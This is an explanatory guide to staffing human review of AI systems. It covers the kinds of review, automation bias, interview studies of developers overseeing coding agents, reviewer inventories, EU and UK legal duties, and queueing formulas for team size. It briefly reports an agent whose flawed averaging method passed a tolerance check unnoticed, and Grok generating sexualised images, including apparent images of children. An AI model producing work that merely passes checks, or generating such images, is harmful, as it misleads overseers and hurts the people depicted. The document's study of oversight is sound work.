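# Staffing human oversight of AI systems with small review teams

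## What reviewing an AI system involves and why review teams are small

Human oversight of an AI system means that people monitor it, judge its outputs, and can intervene or stop it when something goes wrong. Benefits offices, hospitals, banks and software companies rely on this oversight, partly because AI systems make errors that testing before release does not find, and partly because the law requires it for some uses. A reviewer checks the system's outputs, actions or alerts. Some systems have a handful of reviewers or just one.

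Official definitions of human oversight allow for a single reviewer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, describes oversight as the active involvement of "at least one human operator" who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Whether one person is enough in practice depends on the kind of review, the number of cases and the hours that person has available.

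### Three kinds of review

Approval happens before a decision takes effect. For example, when a benefits office's software recommends refusing a claim, a caseworker reads the file and decides before any letter goes out. She needs time to review each case promptly, because the claimant is waiting. She also needs to know the benefit rules and the mistakes the software tends to make. And she needs the authority to disagree with it, which organisations sometimes grant in name only. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers could formally override the category, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work and too little training to do so effectively, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

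Repetition is a further problem. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software, often pause to ask for permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving actions but stop checking them closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's usage data for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, which rose to more than 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at around 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic believes that people move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions favours that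 explanation over simple fatigue, but it does not show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

Monitoring takes place while the system runs. For example, a supervisor in a customer-service centre watches a chatbot's live conversations and takes over when one goes badly. This occupies her whole shift, including the hours in which nothing happens. She must know normal operation well enough to spot a departure from it within seconds, and she must be free to stop the chatbot without first asking a manager. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the system has done or when to press it. They consider monitoring an agent harder than checking its work later, because the person has to interpret a lot of changing information while the agent is still acting.

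Checking a sample of decisions afterwards is the easiest kind of review to fit into a working week, because the reviewer chooses when to check and how many cases to include. For example, if a finance department uses software to approve staff expense claims, an accountant might compare fifty of them with the receipts every Friday. The EDPS notes that any harm may already have happened by then, and that errors outside the sample can go unnoticed. It recommends sampling more heavily where the stakes are high or the system's confidence is low. The accountant also needs the authority to reverse payments and have the software corrected, since otherwise she can only record errors.

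A later check can require a lot of knowledge. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers had an agent compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's mean, so the result fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The team found the error only by going back through the agent's steps, and someone who knew the right answer but not the right method would have missed it.

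Going back through the steps also takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. A reviewer who has to check the method can spend several hours on even a small sample.

### Terms for describing a review team

In the benefits office, the refusals waiting for the caseworker's decision are the *review queue*. When she is unsure about a claim, she passes it to a senior officer. Handing a case to someone with more authority or expertise is called *escalation*. A reviewer can escalate a case, or the AI system can do so directly.

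*Utilisation* is the share of reviewers' available time that incoming reviews take up. If the caseworker has six hours a day for review and reviewing the day's refusals takes four and a half, utilisation is 75 per cent. *Coverage* is the hours when a qualified reviewer is on duty. An office that accepts claims online around the clock but has a reviewer at work only from nine to five on weekdays covers 40 of the week's 168 hours.

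A *sole reviewer* is the only person on duty, or the only person qualified, to review a given system. An office with five caseworkers still has a sole reviewer if only one of them understands the software. That person is usually a *single point of failure*, a part whose absence or error defeats the whole safeguard, because nobody else can check the system's decisions when she is ill or catch a mistake she misses.

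*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It is the main attention problem for the caseworker with a recommendation in front of her. The supervisor in the sixth hour of a quiet shift is exposed mainly to the *vigilance decrement*, which means that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch. Better software does not remove either problem. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines when errors are rare, so a more accurate system can be harder to oversee.

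### How developers oversee software agents

Few studies directly observe people reviewing AI systems at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives one of the more detailed accounts, drawing on interviews of about an hour each with 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. The interviewers asked the developers to explain what they did before, during and after an agent's run, without giving them a definition of oversight.

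The developers described four kinds of work. They set limits in advance, for example by listing things the agent must never delete. They planned the task with the agent and split it into small pieces. They sometimes watched the agent work, and they reviewed the result. The first two happen before the agent has produced anything to review, so a staffing plan that counts only reading time will underestimate the hours needed.

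The developers rarely watched the agents work. Most never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who looked at all tended to skim. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this is because the tasks were small and finished quickly. The developers talked most about reviewing the finished code, which they found slow. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to make a change as small as a font size, because they had not written the code themselves. Others complained that they had to reread everything after each correction, in case the agent had altered something else.

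The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed coped by taking shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed it had followed the plan, some took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and some skimmed for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One developer, working with a software library they had never used, said there was usually no choice but to trust it. Effort also varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, but shortcuts can still let errors through, and the interviews don't show how often that happened.

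The study's 17 participants are too few to represent their profession, and 12 of them worked at the same technology company as the researchers. They were also experienced, well equipped and in charge of fairly small tasks. The findings may not fully apply to other kinds of review, partly because a programmer can run tests, while a caseworker judging a benefit refusal has no comparable check and has to read the file. Samir Passi is an author of this study, of *The Oversight Fallacy* and of the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

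### Why teams stay small while output grows

AI output takes much less time to produce than to review. Tate and Yang, two researchers at Victoria University of Wellington who held a panel discussion with people from industry for business students, describe the effect on offices in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*. They say someone with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, which an expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting. By their account, the person who creates a document used to do about 80 per cent of the work and the reviewer 20 per cent, but now the creator does less than 20 and the reviewer more than 80. Reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go".

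This account is panel testimony without measured hours, and a rise in the reviewer's share of the time does not necessarily mean more review work. If a report once took its creator 40 hours and its reviewer 10, and AI cuts the creator's part to half an hour, the reviewer's share rises from 20 to 95 per cent even though the review still takes 10 hours. The reviewer's workload grows when creators use the time saved to produce more reports, or when the drafts get worse. The panel's account suggests both are happening, since creators now write on subjects in which they have no expertise.

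*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.) The company reached the goal in about ten months. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated tools were reviewing more of them than people were, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The rate at which developers had to undo or repair changes stayed flat, so these measures showed no damage from the lighter review. The company gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools, and the paper treats its results as an upper bound, not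 as typical.

Organisations also tend to add review to jobs that people already have. This happens by default with AI agents because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, the person using the agent for their own work is also supposed to oversee it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,590 people at one large software company, found that the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on code review, or 15 to 25 per cent of a 40-hour week. Nearly all the respondents were software engineers with their own code to write. They found organisational support and resources for review among the most useful remedies. Using AI tools for review was not associated with less difficulty in keeping up.

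Suitable reviewers are also scarce. A reviewer has to know both the subject, such as radiology or credit law, and how the particular system fails. AI may be increasing the skill required. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71 per cent agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed. Fewer people can judge a design than can spot typing errors. The supply of reviewers may also be shrinking. Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment*, an opinion column, argues that credit analysts and claims specialists learned their judgment in junior work that companies now automate first, and that reviewing has little appeal as a career. Tate and Yang also worry about where the next generation of reviewers will come from. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is supported by hiring data.

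Finally, review earns no revenue, and few budgets account for the errors it prevents. Business Today notes that underspending on reviewers may never appear in a return-on-investment calculation. The company that He and colleagues studied, for example, measured success by merged pull requests, a count that reflected the speed-up but not the change in who was reviewing the code. Managers may even conclude that they need fewer staff. A senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang of a plan to cut the engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

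### Small teams and overstretched teams

A small team can be adequate if its qualified reviewers have enough hours for the cases that come in. Suppose each case takes 12 minutes to judge properly and each reviewer has six hours a day. One reviewer with 20 cases a day needs four hours and has two to spare, while ten reviewers with 500 cases need 100 hours and have only 60.

Headcount is also misleading when review is a side duty. Five engineers who each spend eight hours a week on it add up to one full-time reviewer. Growth in output can overstretch a team that was once large enough, even if nobody leaves. Business Today gives the hypothetical example of a team that used to review 50 decisions a day and now faces 500.

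The size of the review queue is a poor guide to whether a team is overloaded. Ten reviewers who have 60 hours between them for 100 hours of work can still clear every case by the end of the day if they cut the time per case from 12 minutes to about seven. The queue will be empty, and every decision will have a recorded human approval. To detect the overload, a manager has to compare the time reviewers spend on each case with the time a proper review takes.

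## Finding out who reviews each system and what the law asks of them

To compare the time reviewers have with the time their cases need, a manager first has to know who the reviewers are. An organisation that keeps a separate record for each AI system can miss that the same person reviews all of them. An inventory lists the systems and their reviewers together, so the overlap is easier to see.

### Making the inventory

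The inventory is a table with one row for each AI system. It should include systems that only recommend decisions to a person. From 2017, Durham Constabulary, an English police force, used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers decided what happened to each suspect, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. Where staff rely that heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

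AI agents belong in the inventory too. The Information Commission's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, set out its expectations for them in October 2026. It suggested registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The owner may not be the person who checks the agent's work, so the inventory needs both names.

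The next column names everyone who may review the system and could take over today's cases without help, including contractors. Names work better than job titles because "duty caseworker" can mean one person or six. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI systems, tells organisations that outsource their reviews to check that the contractor does them at the right stages.

The next step is to list the hours each reviewer is on duty beside the hours the system runs. If two qualified colleagues work alternate shifts, each is the only reviewer for her whole shift, even though they look like a team of two.

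Another column in the inventory records how many hours per week reviewers spend on other work and what their managers measure them on, because a list of names doesn't show whether reviewers have the time and incentive to review properly. Between 2016 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. Employees were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy.

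The inventory also has to record whether the reviewer can stop the system. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A useful entry describes how the reviewer would stop the system, such as "can switch it off from her own screen" or "has to phone the supplier, whose line closes at six".

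The last column names the person who takes over if the reviewer leaves. "To be recruited" means nobody.

Suppose five departments of a town council each fill in a form for their own system. Every form names R. Osei, a data analyst, as the reviewer and asks for at most ten hours of her week. Together, the forms could commit her to as many as 50 hours a week, but no department can see this from its own form.

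| System | Reviewer | Review hours a week | Can she stop it? | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit recommendations | R. Osei | 10 | Yes | M. Lund |
| Benefit fraud alerts | R. Osei | 9 | Yes | Nobody |
| Parking fine appeals | R. Osei | 6 | Yes | M. Lund |
| Website chatbot | R. Osei | 8 | No, only the supplier can | Nobody |
| Screening of job applications | R. Osei | 5 | No, only the head of HR can | Nobody |

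The five reviews add up to 38 hours a week. If Osei's other duties leave her 20 hours, she has nearly twice as much review work as she can do properly. When she goes on holiday, three systems have no reviewer. The council can find both problems by sorting the inventory by person instead of by system. It would need to do this again whenever someone changes jobs or a new system goes live.

### The truck factor

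Software researchers have a measure for this kind of dependence. A project's *truck factor* is the smallest number of developers whose sudden departure would stall it. (The name comes from asking how many of them a truck would have to hit.)

Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculated the truck factor for 133 popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. They used each project's history of changes to work out who knew each file well enough to count as its author. Developers gained credit for creating or changing a file and lost credit as other people changed it. The researchers then removed the developer who had authored the most files, then the next, until more than half the files had no author left. The truck factor was the number of people removed, which was one or two in 65 per cent of the projects.

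They also asked the developers of 67 projects whether the results looked right. In 84 per cent of the usable answers, the developers agreed at least partly that the method had found the main authors. Only 53 per cent agreed at least partly with the truck factor. The method therefore seems better at finding the key people than at predicting how much losing them would harm a project.

The same calculation works on the council's table. If Osei leaves, more than half the systems (three of five) have no reviewer, so the truck factor is one. The 65 per cent figure describes shared software projects, so it doesn't apply to review teams.

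The threshold of one half is also too lenient for human oversight. A program usually keeps working, at least for a while, after its main developer leaves, but an AI system whose reviewer has left keeps making decisions that nobody checks. A stricter measure is the number of people who would have to leave before a given system had no qualified reviewer. That number is one for three of the council's systems.

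The review log is a reasonable substitute for a history of changes, which reviewers don't leave. If Lund has not reviewed a parking appeal in the past six months, the council should probably not count her as a deputy until she has practised.

### Public figures on team size

Public figures for review teams are scarce, and they count different kinds of staff. The best-known recent case is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. In *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, Washington Post reporters Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin wrote that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The team was in charge of preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. The figure comes from two unnamed sources, and the reporters contrast it with dozens of staff on similar teams at rivals such as OpenAI. A small group of senior leaders also shared responsibility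 for product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

That month xAI built its image-editing tools into the social network X. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok then produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment. xAI has since tried to recruit more safety staff. *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, by Dodds, repeats the Post's figure for the team size, so it is not a second source.

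People kept leaving after that. xAI has lost half its founders, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk said some of the exits were due to a restructuring meant to speed up the company's work. Former employees told The Verge that many colleagues had become disillusioned, partly over the lack of safety standards.

The size of the safety team is not enough to show whether a larger one would have prevented the images. Siddiqui and colleagues also report that safety staff at X warned management repeatedly and that xAI deliberately relaxed its rules on sexual material. Managers might have ignored a larger team too, and the same priorities may have led to both the small team and the harmful images. Besides the safety team, xAI had hundreds of "AI tutors" who looked at Grok's output and labelled responses to improve the model. Safety staff at X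 had difficulty working out which xAI team to contact with their concerns, and an inventory that listed names would have helped with that at any team size.

Social networks provide more systematic figures because the EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest platforms to publish how many people they assign to content moderation, broken down by official EU language. Many of these moderators judge posts that automated tools have flagged, so their work is close to reviewing an AI system. X's first report, from late 2023, listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German, 52 for French, two for Italian and one each for Dutch and Polish. A single Dutch-language moderator is off duty for most of the week. In May 2024 the European Commission said that X had since cut its moderators by almost 20 per cent and its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven.

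These figures are old, and they don't show how many harmful posts the moderators missed. Platforms can also route posts through translation software or to moderators who read a second language. But the figures illustrate why an organisation should count reviewers separately for each skill that a case requires.

Surveys of AI governance staff are a poor substitute for such counts. In 2025 the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the software company Credo AI surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries, and 77 per cent said their organisations were working on AI governance. But people in governance roles typically write policies, assess risks and approve purchases, so an organisation can have a large governance team and only one person reading benefit refusals.

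### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains detailed rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who is eligible for public benefits. Article 14 mainly requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

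Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must monitor the system and assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Somebody therefore needs the power to suspend use, which is one reason for the "can she stop it?" column.

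Neither article sets a headcount, a caseload or a minimum time per case. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has specified. A deployer can therefore satisfy the Act with a sole reviewer in principle, but would find it harder to argue that she has the necessary support if nobody can replace her and she has 38 hours of work to fit into 20.

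The exception is Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan to unlock a door. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

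A team of two therefore cannot cover an absence. Suppose a stadium lawfully uses such a system to look for banned visitors and has two trained verifiers. If one is ill on the day of a game, the stadium cannot act on any match the system produces.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

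### What the UK regulator expects

UK data protection law applies its test for human involvement to individual decisions. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as "solely automated" if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Extra duties apply if such a decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, for example by refusing them a benefit or a job.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains what would count as meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). For every decision, the reviewer should assess it before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the outcome. Spot checks, such as a benefits office's weekly sample of refusals, can be useful but are not enough, because the decisions outside the sample receive no human involvement.

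The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a review of automated recruitment in which most employers said that their software only supported decisions by scoring candidates for hiring managers to choose among. But the employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. In one case study, a manager who had been trained to review every score concentrated on candidates marked green and only glanced at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same manager's involvement can therefore be meaningful for some applicants but not for others.

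Employers can respond in two ways, which require very different amounts of staff time. They can have a person properly review every application, or they can accept that the rejections are automated and give applicants the legal safeguards, which include an explanation of the decision and a human review on request. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job. Reviewing every application at six minutes each takes 200 hours. If the employer reviews only on request, and 100 people ask for a review that takes 45 minutes, the total is 75 hours.

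The second route needs fewer hours but has a deadline. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation must act on a request without undue delay and within one month. It can take two further months if the request is complex or the person has made several. Requests may well arrive together if all the rejections go out on the same day. The law also restricts the second route for decisions based on sensitive information such as health data, allowing them only with explicit consent or under certain other conditions.

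The ICO's audit toolkit addresses workload more directly than the AI Act does. The ICO tells organisations to give reviewers "a manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their tasks. It does not say how many cases are manageable, although some other fields set numerical limits. The ICO also asks for independent reviewers who can influence senior decisions, with reporting lines written into their job descriptions.

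Older guidance, the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its output. Frequent agreement alone doesn't prove poor review, since the system may usually be right. An organisation therefore needs a record of what the reviewer considered, and writing it takes time. The guidance also suggests that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer sees only the data the system used. A caseworker may have to phone the claimant, which adds time to each case.

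Most of this is not binding in the way the statute is. The 2026 guidance on automated decisions is a draft, and the ICO's consultation on it closed on 29 May, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027. In mid-November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". But the legal test of meaningful human involvement already applies, and an employer whose managers only glance at the red candidates could fail it.

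## Calculating how many reviewers a system needs

The AI Act and the ICO leave the number of reviewers to each organisation. An organisation can calculate it from how many cases arrive and how long each one takes, as long as it allows for times when several arrive at once.

### The staffing formula

The starting point is the number of reviewers whom the work would occupy without a pause:

> cases per hour × share sent to review × minutes per review ÷ minutes per hour that a reviewer can give

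Suppose an insurer's AI system makes 1,600 decisions on small claims in an eight-hour day, or 200 an hour. The insurer sends 7 per cent of them to a person, so 14 cases an hour reach the review queue. Each case takes six minutes to review, so every hour brings 84 minutes of work, enough to occupy 1.4 reviewers working the full 60 minutes. One reviewer would handle 10 cases an hour, fall behind by four, and end the day with 32 unreviewed. Two reviewers would keep up, with a utilisation of 70 per cent.

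The last term of the formula is easy to overestimate. If the two reviewers also answer the phone and can each review for only 48 minutes an hour, the same 84 minutes of work occupies 1.75 people, and utilisation rises to 87.5 per cent.

The minutes per review should include all work until the case is closed, such as opening the file, phoning the claimant and writing down the reasons. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions that receive more AI-written material than they can check, divides the work on each item into identifying what kind of statement it is, judging it, and acting on the judgment, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. Naito argues that a more accurate AI system mainly reduces the time spent judging. An insurer that upgrades its software should therefore not expect review time to fall in proportion to the errors.

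### Why reviewers need spare time

Hiring exactly 1.4 reviewers, one full-time and one working two days a week, would put utilisation at 100 per cent, and the queue would keep growing because cases arrive unevenly. When none comes in for 20 minutes, the reviewers cannot save that time for later, and when six come in together, most of them have to wait. A team with no spare time never catches up after a busy spell. Lecture slides from the American University of Beirut (2024) give the general rule that a queue grows indefinitely once incoming work equals or exceeds the team's capacity.

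Queueing theory gives an estimate of the wait at lower levels. In the simplest model, cases arrive at random and independently of one another, and review times vary widely around their average (they follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and long ones rare). Reviewers take cases in order of arrival, and no case leaves the queue without a review. Let λ be the number of cases arriving per hour and μ the number one reviewer can finish per hour. Utilisation, ρ, is then λ ÷ μ. Lecture notes from the National University of Singapore derive the average number of cases waiting, λ² ÷ μ(μ − λ). Dividing that by λ gives the average wait for a single reviewer:

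> average wait = ρ ÷ (μ − λ)

A reviewer who can finish 10 cases an hour and receives seven has a utilisation of 0.7. The average wait is 0.7 ÷ (10 − 7) hours, or 14 minutes. A similar formula, 1 ÷ (μ − λ), gives 20 minutes because it also includes the time the reviewer spends on the case, according to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

For several reviewers who share one queue, the calculation uses a longer formula called Erlang C. Call centres set their staffing levels with it, according to RemNote's *Introduction to Queueing Theory*. With two reviewers it simplifies to:

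> average wait = ρ² ÷ μ(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the number of cases that arrive per hour divided by the number the two reviewers together can finish per hour. At the insurer, which has two reviewers and receives 14 cases an hour, a case waits an average of 0.49 ÷ 5.1 hours, or just under six minutes. The table shows the results of both formulas for reviews that take six minutes on average.

| Utilisation | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, two reviewers sharing a queue |
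|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 70% | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 85% | 34 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 95% | 114 minutes | 56 minutes |

As reviewers get busier, waits rise slowly at first and then very fast. Raising utilisation from 70 to 85 per cent adds about a fifth to the work and more than doubles the wait. Raising it from 85 to 95 per cent adds another 12 per cent to the work and more than triples the wait.

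Sharing a queue also shortens waits. If the insurer gave each of its two reviewers a separate inbox with seven cases an hour, cases would wait 14 minutes on average, because one reviewer could be idle while the other had a backlog. Putting the same cases in one queue cuts the average wait to six minutes without hiring anyone. This only works if both reviewers are qualified for all the cases, which is another reason to record qualifications in the inventory.

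The average wait does not show how many cases wait much longer. Under the same model, at 70 per cent utilisation, about 16 per cent of cases wait more than half an hour with a single reviewer, compared with about 3 per cent when two reviewers share a queue.

The right level of utilisation depends on how long a case can safely wait. If the insurer allows an average wait of ten minutes, its two reviewers can take nearly 16 cases an hour. At the current 14 cases an hour, a third reviewer would cut the average wait to about 45 seconds, which would be excessive for small claims but might be justified for an agent that is about to change a patient's prescription. The accountant who samples expense claims on Fridays has no queue, so she can plan to fill the whole afternoon. High utilisation also risks overloading reviewers, who then tend to review less carefully.

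### Where AI workloads break the assumptions

The assumption that cases arrive at random is often wrong for AI systems, because software frequently works in batches. If the insurer's system processed all its claims overnight, the reviewers would find 112 cases at nine in the morning. The average case would wait about two and three-quarter hours, even though utilisation over the day would still be 70 per cent. Errors also arrive in clusters. If a hospital changes the layout of its invoices and the software can no longer read them, every claim from that hospital may go to review on the same day. People who submit cases may be using AI too. Naito reports that applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and that the trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting. An average from a quiet month is a poor guide to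 such peaks, which need a separate plan.

Review times can be even more uneven than the simple model allows. Suppose nine claims in ten take three minutes and the tenth takes 33, because the reviewer has to reconstruct what the system did. The average is still six minutes. Slides from the University of Calgary give the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, in which the queue lengthens as the variance of review times increases. For a single reviewer at 70 per cent utilisation, the average wait rises from 14 minutes to about 23. If every review took exactly six minutes, the average wait would be seven minutes. An organisation that has a separate specialist can therefore shorten its queue by passing the rare long cases to that person.

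An AI agent whose work a reviewer rejects will usually submit a new version, so counting only original cases underestimates the workload. If reviewers reject one in five submissions, including new versions, 14 cases an hour become 17.5, and the two reviewers' utilisation rises from 70 to 87.5 per cent.

Finally, reviewers in the model work at the same speed however long the queue is. If a team's actual waits are much shorter than the formula predicts, it may simply have quiet days, but its manager should check that the reviewers are not rushing.

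For these reasons, the formulas are more useful for ruling out a plan than for approving one. If the simple model already gives an unacceptable wait, batches and long cases will probably make it worse. A plan that passes still needs testing against real arrival times, which a spreadsheet can replay case by case.

### Covering nights and weekends

The calculation so far gives the number of seats, or people at their desks. An employee fills a seat for fewer hours than their contract states, and 32 productive hours is a reasonable planning figure for a 40-hour week. The eight-hour difference adds up to 416 hours a year. Twenty-five days of leave, eight public holidays, five sick days and a half-hour break on each remaining workday use up almost all of those hours, so the 32-hour figure allows practically no time for training or meetings.

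A system that runs around the clock needs a reviewer for 168 hours a week. Dividing 168 by 32 gives 5.25 people for one seat. In practice that means six people, or five and a part-timer. The same division applies to office hours. The insurer's two seats, open 40 hours a week, need 80 ÷ 32, or 2.5 people. If it employs only two, they have 64 productive hours a week for 56 hours of reviews, and their utilisation is 87.5 per cent instead of 70. (The lost time should enter the calculation only once. A manager who has already reduced the minutes per hour to allow for breaks should not take the breaks off the weekly hours as well.)

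The volume of work makes little difference to the minimum number of reviewers needed at night. If the insurer's system received one doubtful case per hour after midnight, the night reviewer would be busy 10 per cent of the time, but someone would still have to be there. Staffing one seat around the clock and a second during office hours requires 208 hours a week, or 6.5 people.

Google publishes minimum sizes for comparable teams. Its site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, take turns being on call to respond when something fails. Google's *Being On-Call* limits on-call duty to 25 per cent of an engineer's time and puts two people on call at once, a primary and a secondary. Filling both roles within that limit takes eight engineers, each on call for one week in four. For a team split between two sites, Google suggests at least six engineers at each, to keep to the 25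 per cent rule and prevent either site from becoming too small.

Google's minimum of eight people for two roles is lower than the 10.5 needed to staff two review seats continuously, because on-call engineers only have to act when an alert arrives. That lets them take week-long shifts, which someone reading insurance claims continuously could not do. The minimum is therefore a fair guide for people whom an AI system rarely contacts, such as the senior officer who receives escalations at night, but it is too low for a seat with a steady flow of cases.

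Google's reasoning applies to AI oversight better than its numbers do. Google decides how much of a person's time on-call duty may take and derives the team size from that. If the insurer wanted its reviewers to spend only a quarter of their 32 productive hours a week on review, because they also had claims of their own to handle, one round-the-clock seat would need 21 people. The approach predates AI agents. *Being an On-Call Engineer* (Spadaccini and Guliani, 2015) describes its main principles as something Google's engineers had developed over years.

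### Estimating the inputs from a pilot

Before launch, an organisation usually has to guess what share of cases will need review and how many minutes each will take. A pilot on real cases measures both, but a small pilot leaves a wide margin of error. If 14 of 200 pilot cases go to review, the best estimate is 7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 11 per cent. The insurer's two reviewers would be at 42 per cent utilisation at the low end and would have more work than they can do at the high end. If 140 of 2,000 cases go to review, the interval narrows to between 6 and 8 per cent, which puts utilisation at roughly 60 to 80 per cent. The insurer could collect 2,000 cases in little more than a day, but it should spread them over several weeks to include busy and quiet periods.

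A planner needs the mean number of minutes per review, not the median. In the example where nine claims take three minutes each and the tenth takes 33, the median is three minutes. Using it in the formula gives 0.7 reviewers, so one person would seem to be enough for work that actually occupies 1.4. Naito suggests using recorded review times to find which countable features of a case, such as its length or number of references, predict how long its review takes. An insurer could then forecast the effect of a shift towards longer claims. Naito notes that nobody has yet validated a score combining such features against actual review times.

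The share sent to review also depends on which cases the organisation picks. Many systems attach a confidence level to each output, and the organisation sends everything below a threshold to a person. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how to choose that threshold in *READY or Not*, a paper from the AI data company Scale AI. They tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence in each answer as a percentage.

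The researchers randomly split the cases into two halves. On the first half, they looked for the threshold that sent the fewest cases to a clinician while the agent and clinician together still reached a target share of correct answers. They added a margin of five percentage points, because a threshold tuned to one set of cases tends to do worse on the next. They applied the threshold unchanged to the second half, where an agent passed only if the lower end of the confidence interval reached the target. Across the targets they tried, 95 per cent of the thresholds passed with the margin and 46 per cent passed without it.

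The combined reliability, R, comes from a short formula:

> R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here c is the share of cases the organisation accepts without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct.

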